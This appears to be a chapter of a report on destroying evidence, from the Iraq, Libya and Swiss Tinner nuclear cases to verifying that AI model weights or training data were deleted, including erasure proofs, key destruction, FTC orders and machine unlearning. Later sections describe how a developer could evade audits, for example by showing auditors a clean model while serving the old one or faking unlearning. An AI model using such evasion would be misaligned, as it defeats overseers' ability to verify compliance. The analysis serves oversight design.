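After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to declare its banned weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned only what the IAEA already knew. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its missiles and chemical and biological weapons, along with records of them. It admitted part of this in 1992 but denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

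When inspectors returned in late 2002 after a four-year absence, Iraq truthfully said that it had no such weapons left. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. But Iraq could not prove its claim. It said, for example, that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had poured away what remained in 1991. UN inspectors knew roughly how much nutrient Iraq had imported for growing bacteria, and calculated that it could have made about three times that amount. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that the total might be 25,000 litres.

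The calculation gave only an upper limit, because nobody outside Iraq knew how much of the nutrient its scientists had used. Iraq offered to test the soil where it said it had dumped the anthrax. The tests might show that someone had poured anthrax into the ground, but not whether it was 8,000 litres or 800. An inspector present in 1991 could have measured the tanks before they were emptied.

Iraq's earlier lies made this worse. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former military head of the nuclear programme, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large batch of documents it had withheld. After that, inspectors would have been foolish to accept without evidence a claim that records no longer existed.

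The nuclear inspectors were in a stronger position than their colleagues, since they could account for uranium and visit the factories needed to enrich it. Kelley says they thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme by 2003. Their evidence included the hard drives they had copied in Baghdad. But people who wanted inspections to continue indefinitely could always point to something unchecked. One recurring rumour was that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in graveyards. The inspectors had sound technical reasons to disbelieve it and did not want to dig up the dead. Their critics then listed the graveyards as a lead nobody had followed.

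The destruction of 1991 left Iraq without evidence when it most needed it, though better records might not have prevented the war. In Kelley's view, the United States had already made up its mind, and it pressed his team to say publicly that issues remained unsettled, choosing minor ones that might never be resolved. He also rejects the popular theory that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter an attack, because Iraqi officials said plainly and often that the nuclear work had stopped.

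Even the uranium accounts were imperfect. According to Kelley, the IAEA concluded in 2012 that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. In 2014, some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul.

### Evidence that inspectors destroyed

Kelley's first lesson from his career is "Do not destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible." He is criticising his own side as well as the countries he inspected. In 1991 his colleagues in Iraq feared the UN might send them home within months, so they broke up uranium centrifuges and blew up buildings before anyone had studied them properly. When they later asked about one of the buildings, an Iraqi official replied that they must have known what it was if they had blown it up. Because of the destruction, they never learned how Iraq's designs for the spinning rotors had developed, or how well some of its experiments had worked.

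The IAEA nearly made the same mistake with paper documents in Libya. Libya gave up its failing nuclear programme in December 2003 and revealed that it had drawings and instructions for a bomb from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a senior figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, identifies the design as that of a Chinese warhead tested in 1966.

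The IAEA's director general first told his inspectors to destroy the drawings in Libya and verify that they had done so. He then recognised that the drawings were legal evidence, and that a country with nuclear weapons could learn from them. The IAEA did not want to store them, because it lacked adequate security for such secrets. Two inspectors with security clearances, Kelley and a French colleague, had one day to read them. The drawings then went to the United States and Britain for safekeeping but remain IAEA property.

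One day with the drawings was enough for the inspectors to work out which machine tools and explosives Libya would have needed. They used this to decide what to look for in about 20 Libyan facilities. They could not have done so if the drawings had already been destroyed.

Libyan officials said they had never studied the drawings or used them to make plans. Kelley writes that it is "impossible to answer" whether the inspectors had removed the only copies, and that inspectors "just have to do their best."

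### The Tinner files

The Swiss authorities held more dangerous drawings from the same network and chose to destroy them. Friedrich Tinner, an engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had worked for Khan and, at some point, for American intelligence. *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, reconstructs the case. Swiss prosecutors learned that six American agents had searched the family's premises in June 2003 and copied all the electronic data without Switzerland's permission.

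Swiss police seized the Tinner family's files in November 2004. The computer files came to more than 1,000 megabytes and were encrypted, according to Albright. The prosecutors asked the IAEA for help, and in spring 2006 its experts found about 200 pages of plans for nuclear weapons. These weapons were smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the Libyan design, and would have fitted on a missile. In October 2006 officials noticed that the Tinners still had the originals of the seized data. The police went back for them and collected so much more material, much of it duplicates, that nobody had sorted it a year later.

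The American government wanted the plans out of Switzerland. In November 2006 it offered to guard them and to give Swiss prosecutors access. The justice minister did not take up the offer, and the cabinet never discussed it. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything that police had seized, business papers as well as weapon designs. The justice ministry argued that sorting the papers would take a lot of work, would expose the secrets to more experts and might still miss something. It also told the cabinet that the criminal case would probably collapse.

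The shredding did not start before February 2008, though press reports often date it to 2007. By that February, the IAEA had advised the Swiss to destroy the weapon and enrichment papers first and had asked them to wait before destroying the rest, which might identify undiscovered members of Khan's network. The chief prosecutor also asked for a delay, and the cabinet agreed to postpone part of the destruction until the end of May. IAEA staff supervised the destruction, which the Swiss president announced on 23 May.

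Seven months later a prosecutor found 39 binders of the same evidence in his office's own archive. The Commissions de gestion's *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) explains how they survived. In 2006, when the police finished their report on the case, they offered the prosecutors a spare copy with all its attachments. Staff accepted it without telling the prosecutor in charge, ran out of shelf space and sent it to the archive, where everyone forgot about it. Two courts also had copies. The government missed all of these even though it had spent weeks collecting every copy, with the full authority of the cabinet and no apparent reason to deceive itself.

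The binders led to a second dispute. An IAEA expert marked 103 pages as weapon plans, or 58 after officials removed duplicates. In June 2009 the cabinet decided to shred those pages and replace them with sheets describing what each had contained. A federal court objected that the sheets might not be enough for a fair trial. In July the investigating magistrate, with help from the Bern cantonal police, searched the federal police headquarters and seized a safe that he thought held the keys to the files. The cabinet eventually postponed the destruction until the case was over.

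The Tinner case ended in September 2012 with a plea bargain under which none of the Tinners returned to prison. In March 2013 the Swiss justice ministry destroyed the remaining copies of the files under IAEA supervision, except for a few enrichment papers that the IAEA had asked to keep, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

These steps did not eliminate every copy of the design. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* cites a report that investigators had also found it on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the files, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them.

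### Removing a danger or keeping evidence

The Swiss cabinet had to consider that a stolen copy of a compact warhead design could save a country like North Korea years of work. Switzerland had also promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2009 the IAEA told the Swiss that a country without such weapons should not normally hold documents of this kind. It said a country prosecuting a smuggler could keep them for a while if it strictly limited who saw them, but that destroying them was the safest course once the prosecution no longer needed them.

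The parliamentary committee thought the cabinet had overreacted. Sixteen months had passed between the justice minister learning of the plans and the order to destroy them, without a serious security alert, and guards could have protected the files better. The committee later wrote that a sovereign state ought to be able to keep fewer than a hundred pages in a safe place. A diplomat made the same point to Crail, saying that the Swiss "can guard a few CDs" if they could protect all those numbered bank accounts.

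The diplomat suspected that the real aim was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. Some evidence supports this. Senior American officials had repeatedly raised the case with Swiss ministers, and in August 2007 the cabinet had refused to let prosecutors pursue the espionage charges. In 2009 it also tried to withhold from the magistrate a binder about the family's work with American agencies. The committee saw evidence that both governments had an interest in destroying all the files, but it kept the details secret. The suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out, because a government can want to protect a secret and also sincerely fear a bomb design, and because most of the files are gone.

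The strongest case against the Swiss decision concerns the business papers. Invoices are no use for building a bomb, but they might have shown who else had bought the design. By ordering them destroyed too, the cabinet risked making the surviving copies of the design harder to find. The destruction also hurt both the prosecution and the defence, whose lawyers could say that the shredded files would have cleared their clients. Khan, under house arrest in Pakistan, said the files would have cleared him too.

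The IAEA's plan to deal with the most dangerous papers first and read the rest would have prevented much of this loss. So would the American offer, but the Swiss would have had to rely on a government whose own secrets were in the files.

### Skill that nobody has written down

If the Swiss had found and burned every copy of the plans, the people who drew them could still have drawn them again. Conversely, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the ability to build nuclear weapons could fade even if every plan survived, because plans leave out much of what a designer knows.

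The missing part is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' definition of it as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The usual example is riding a bicycle, because a person can read a perfect description of it and still fall off. A document or computer file can carry explicit knowledge, but people mostly pick up tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it.

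Their argument is roughly that designing a weapon takes judgement, for instance about how far to trust a computer calculation that simplifies what happens in an explosion. Designers acquire this judgement over years, from older colleagues and from seeing their predictions tested. If design work stops and the older generation retires without training successors, that judgement is lost. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have the drawings but would have to rediscover much of the rest. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in what they call an "important (though qualified) sense".

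MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with designers and on the history of the first weapons. Physicists had expected the bomb itself to be easy to make once they had the uranium or plutonium. In The Independent, the two wrote that Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

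Later programmes had better information but did not go much faster. Los Alamos took a little over two years from its opening in 1943 to the first test. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years later. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its first test came more than five years after it decided in 1947 to build a bomb. A lack of skill explains only part of these delays, since both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium.

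A better example dates from the 2000s, after the article was published, when the United States wanted to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from what remained, but the product was wrong. They eventually found that the original recipe had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The first makers had never known about it, so even a complete archive would not have recorded it. The engineers still solved the problem in a matter of years.

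### The critics' case

Sceptics can point to an American government experiment from the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory hired three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967, although nobody had passed on any tacit knowledge of bomb design to them, they had a design on paper that the laboratory considered credible.

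The experiment shows that capable newcomers can reinvent a design, which is a weaker claim than the one MacKenzie and Spinardi denied. The three participants never had to cast metal or shape explosives. When they wanted a test result, they described the test to the laboratory's experts, who worked out the result for them, and a hostile government could not get that help.

South Africa is a harder case for the theory. Its bombs fired one piece of uranium into another, the simplest method known, and a fairly small team built them without a nuclear test. A country loses less knowledge when it gives up a weapon that takes less skill to build. Modern computers and machine tools also do some of what craftsmen used to do by hand, and anyone starting again would already know that a bomb is possible.

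It is also unclear how much skill matters compared with the other things a country needs to build a bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins by listing what is needed, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and somewhere to test. Most governments would find the uranium the biggest obstacle. Inspectors can also count it, so they have good reason to focus on it.

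Skill may still affect how long disarmament lasts. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, institutions and habits of thought. That erosion takes time, and for years after South Africa shredded its plans, the people who had built the bombs were alive and could remember how. Destroying the papers would have slowed a successor government that wanted the weapons back, but probably less if it could hire the builders.

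The same would be true of Tarn's twelve researchers. If an inspector burned their notebook, they could rewrite most of it within days. If they also stopped working on the method and took other jobs, they would slowly lose their feel for which settings work and which warnings to ignore. But a newcomer could probably recover a lost training method much faster than a lost bomb design. An AI researcher can often test a guess overnight on a few chips, while a bomb designer might wait months for a test. Reusing a copy of Heron's weights would take even less skill.

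## Destroying digital files: erasure proofs, deletion orders and AI models

An inspector can watch Tarn's researchers burn their notebook. If a government orders Tarn to delete Heron's weights, there is much less to watch, and Tarn's report that it has complied could mean any of three things:

- a particular drive no longer holds the weights;
- Tarn no longer has a copy anywhere;
- no copy exists anywhere in the world.

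Engineers can prove under certain conditions that a drive is blank, but they have no way to prove that an organisation has kept no copy of an ordinary file, let alone that nobody else has one.

### How fast a file can leave

If Heron has a trillion weights of two bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. A one-megabyte plan for training Heron is only 8 million bits, which the same connection could copy in 0.8 milliseconds.

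Tarn could slow a thief by limiting the speed of its outgoing connections. At 10 megabits a second, copying out the weights would take 18 days, and a guard might notice, but copying out the plan would still take less than a second. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside one well-secured data centre and watch that building closely. An inspector who had done this since before training began would have some reason to believe that no copy had left. Arriving on the day of the deletion would be too late, because someone could have copied the weights in any half-hour of the previous months.

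### The *Guardian*'s computers

In July 2013, after British officials threatened legal action, the *Guardian* destroyed computers in London that held files Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, had told the officials that other copies existed in the United States and Brazil, but they still wanted the London copies destroyed. Staff took angle grinders and drills to the machines in the basement while two specialists from GCHQ watched.

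Officials could be as sure as anyone can be that the files on those machines were destroyed. The campaign group Privacy International later examined the remains and found damage to the drives and to small chips that control the keyboard and trackpad. Such chips can store a little data, perhaps enough for a password.

Everyone involved knew that the files still existed, and the newspaper kept reporting from them in New York. Officials had said they feared that foreign spies would break into the London office. If that was the real reason, the destruction did achieve something, because it left one fewer place to steal the files from.

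### Proving that a device is blank

A verifier can also check that a small device has been erased without opening it. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* proposed a method for cheap sensors that might contain malicious programs. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with other data, rather than searching for the programs.

1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device's memory can hold. The device writes them over everything it has stored, except a small program in memory that nobody can alter.
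2. The last bits to arrive, at least 128 of them, serve as a key. The device uses the key to compute a short checksum of all the other random bits, and sends back the checksum.
3. The verifier has kept the random bits, so it can compute the same checksum and compare.

If the device secretly keeps 1,000 bits of its old data, it has no room for 1,000 of the new bits, and it cannot make room by compressing them, because random data does not compress. It also cannot compute the checksum as the bits arrive and then discard them, as it could with an ordinary hash, because the checksum requires a key that is sent last. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random bits took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest checksum took 28.

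The verifier can save time by asking for a checksum of a random sample of the memory. In the paper's example, the memory has 5,120 blocks, malicious code fills 51 of them and the sample covers 512. The paper's formula gives about a 99.4 per cent chance of detecting the code (the paper prints 99.94). This may be good enough for malicious code, but a secret can be much smaller. A one-kilobyte note would fill eight blocks, and by the same formula the sample would miss it about 45 per cent of the time.

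Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has added any, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. A device with outside help could easily cheat by passing the random bits to a second machine, which would compute the checksum while the old data stayed on the device.

According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), every protocol for proving erasure up to 2019 relied on the device having no outside help. Newer protocols time the device's answers to a series of questions, because consulting a distant helper would delay them. Their guarantee is a little weaker. For a device with 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 timed exchanges can show that it has erased 90 per cent of that memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

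A similar technique, proof of space, lets a computer show that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that this is a poor substitute for an erasure proof because existing versions use much more memory than they can prove they use, so a large part of the device might still hold old data.

The same principle applies to Tarn's drives, though they are much bigger than a sensor, and Amodo Design's memory wipes use it on AI chips. Filling a 2-terabyte drive over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes, the same time as copying the weights. It would be harder to know how much storage the drive really has, because many drives keep spare space that only their own controller can reach. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish these methods from permanent destruction, which has to prevent a forensic laboratory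 from recovering traces of the old data.

Even a perfect erasure proof would cover only the drive the inspector tests. Tarn could copy Heron to another drive beforehand and still pass.

### Destroying the only key

Destroying the only key to an encrypted file makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, even forgotten backups that no drill or erasure test can reach. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing what AI systems remember about their users, gives each item its own key and deletes the item by destroying that key, because physical deletion in a cloud is "nearly impossible to verify". *Forget the Lineage* (2026) also uses key destruction to erase the memory of AI agents.

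| | Destroying the file | Destroying the only key |
|---|---|---|
| What Tarn must erase | 2 terabytes, on every drive and backup | 32 bytes, wherever it has stored the key |
| A forgotten encrypted backup | Still opens with the key | Becomes unreadable |
| A forgotten unencrypted copy | Survives | Survives |
| A secret copy of the key | Opens only encrypted copies that Tarn missed | Opens every encrypted copy |

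It is hard to prove that a destroyed key was the only copy. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so someone could write it on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits, or copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in about 26 billionths of a second. Courts can punish people who withhold a key, but they cannot easily tell whether someone who says it is gone has kept a copy. The weights also have to be unencrypted while Heron is running, so an engineer could have copied them then. The encrypted files remain too, and could be read if someone one day breaks the cipher.

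Tarn could reduce the need for trust by sharing control of the key before training began. An inspectorate would hold one share and Tarn the other, as the two Clipper agencies each held one, and the shares would come together only inside a sealed processor. The inspectorate could then destroy its share and know that the encrypted copies were useless, whatever Tarn did with the other. That assurance would still depend on the processor never having leaked the whole key or the unencrypted weights. The arrangement would not help with a model that Tarn had already trained in the ordinary way.

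### Certified deletion with quantum information

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares encryption to locking a document in a safe. Someone who has the safe but not the key can prove they have given up the document by returning the safe. This doesn't work for an ordinary digital file, because they can return the encrypted file and keep a perfect copy. Quantum information generally can't be copied, and Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encryption scheme in which the holder can prove they have given up the encrypted data.

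The design uses qubits, quantum objects such as single particles of light. A sender can write a bit on a qubit in one of two ways, A or B. Reading an A qubit as a B qubit gives a random answer and destroys the bit. Suppose Tarn wants an inspectorate to store an encrypted memo that the inspectorate may later have to delete.

1. Tarn writes random bits on a string of qubits, some in way A and some in way B, and keeps the pattern secret. It scrambles the memo with a number calculated from the A bits and sends everything to the inspectorate.
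2. To delete the memo, the inspectorate reads every qubit in way B and sends Tarn the results, which are ordinary text.
3. Tarn checks the results for the B qubits. The inspectorate does not know which these are, so it is very unlikely to get them right without also destroying the A bits.
4. If the inspectorate later obtains the key, it can no longer recover the memo.

Broadbent and Islam proved that this works however much computing power the holder has. Tarn must not release the key until it has the results, because someone with both the key and the qubits could read the memo and still produce a convincing certificate. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the method to public-key encryption and to senders with only ordinary equipment, for possible use in future quantum cloud services.

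This method doesn't help with a file that already exists in ordinary form. Heron's weights are stored as ordinary bits on drives. If Tarn encoded them in qubits and certified that it had deleted the qubits, the weights would still be on the drives. The method also doesn't help with a memo that people have read on a screen. It could be useful for copies that inspectors store but never open, although the weights would need more than 16 trillion qubits. Encoding only the key to an encrypted copy would take far fewer. Someone would still have to keep the qubits undisturbed until deletion, which is much harder than sending and reading them.

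### Orders to delete AI models

Regulators that order deletion today rely on the company's word, with a penalty for lying. In 2021 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), settled a case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly from its users' faces. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice and interview any staff who agreed to talk.

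The threat of prosecution gives the person who certifies a deletion a strong reason to check, but that person can still miss a copy by honest mistake. The Swiss cabinet overlooked 39 binders of the Tinner files while trying to find every copy, and digital files are harder to find than binders.

An order can require the deletion of models that may never have existed. In March 2022 a court approved the FTC's settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had to destroy any "work product", including models, built on data they had illegally collected from children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any models on the data. An outsider could not tell whether a company with no such models had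 deleted them or never had any.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, covered copies held outside the company. Announced in 2023, it gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to identify everyone else who had received them, tell them to delete their copies, demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. The duty to contact recipients did not extend to government bodies, so a police force could keep what Rite Aid had given it. Other recipients were not parties to the case, so Rite Aid could ask them to delete their copies but could not force them to.

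A company may have used data for years before anyone orders its deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, which trained facial-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai, which nobody had accused of breaking the law, certified on 7 April that it had deleted 3 million photos. Clarifai then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not passed the photos on. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had trained or how long it had used them.

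In the largest recent case, authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 482,000 works. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, but not its Claude models. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the court had ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic therefore had to pay for the library, and the court never had to consider whether a model should be destroyed.

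### Why a model cannot prove that it has forgotten

Instead of deleting a whole model, a company may offer to remove the influence of particular data from it, which researchers call unlearning. The dependable way to do this is to retrain the model without the data. For Heron this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Tarn would prefer to adjust the existing weights. An inspector would then want to know whether the adjustment had worked.

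*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to check whether a model has forgotten data, and divides them into tests of the model's behaviour and tests of its weights. If Heron no longer answers questions about a deleted document, it may have forgotten the document or learned to refuse. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that examining the weights cannot establish whether the document has been forgotten either.

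At each step of training, a computer works out how each example in a small batch would change the weights, and applies the average. Suppose two examples would change one weight by 2 and by 6, so the weight changes by 4. Two other examples, which would change it by 3 and by 5, also give 4. If someone asks Tarn to forget the example that gave 6, Tarn can say that it used the other pair. That pair would have produced the same weights, so Tarn can claim to have forgotten the example without changing them.

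Thudi and colleagues found such substitute batches for standard models and datasets, to within a small error, and an inspector has to allow for small rounding errors. These models were much smaller than Heron, and a forger would have to find substitutes for every step that had used the unwanted data. But whatever the model's size, if the same weights can result from training with or without a document, an inspector cannot tell from the weights whether the document was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure.

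*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) takes up that suggestion. The company first proves cryptographically that it trained the model on a particular dataset. When someone asks it to remove an item, it also proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the item is not in the new dataset. The method worked for simple statistical models and neural networks, but training on Heron's scale would be far more demanding.

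*Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes how a dishonest company could also prepare a clean model to show the auditor and go on answering customers with the old one. As with the second drive, even a complete proof about the tested copy gives the auditor no information about any others.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods against four goals: make the model forget the data, preserve its other abilities, hide from outsiders what it had forgotten, and leave a measurable difference that the company could show a user as evidence. No method met all four, though three failed only because they damaged the model's other abilities.

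In the proposed solution, the original model drafts each answer. A filter rejects the draft if the original model assigns it a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, which suggests that it contains forgotten material. This brought large improvements, but the company has to keep the original model and run it for every question. The company also computes the evidence itself. A user who wanted the data deleted would get only a reliable promise that the service will not repeat it.

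### The duty to keep evidence

A deletion order may conflict with a duty to preserve the same material. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that another law or a court required it to keep, but the company had to describe in detail what it was keeping and why. Once the duty to preserve ended, the company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted that material too.

Without such an arrangement, users can lose a protection they relied on. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

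After an accident with an AI model, the greater danger is that the evidence will disappear. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that none of the three laws specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Suppose Tarn's systems delete agents' logs after 30 days. Tarn could meet California's deadline by reporting an incident on the fifteenth day, then let the logs expire two weeks later. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor who came in the spring would find no logs from the previous autumn.

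Other laws fill part of the gap. American companies must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. But Tarn's lawyers might sincerely expect no lawsuit over an incident that harmed nobody, even though investigators could learn the most from that incident. A rule suspending routine deletion once an incident is reported would be simple to write, and Tarn's main expense would be storage.

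The model itself may be both the danger and the best evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI encrypted the research model involved. A court could make such an arrangement more secure by holding one share of the key while the developer held the other. Neither could use the model alone, but investigators could test it if both consented. After the case, either could make the encrypted copies useless by destroying its share. The court would still have to trust that the developer had not kept an unencrypted copy.
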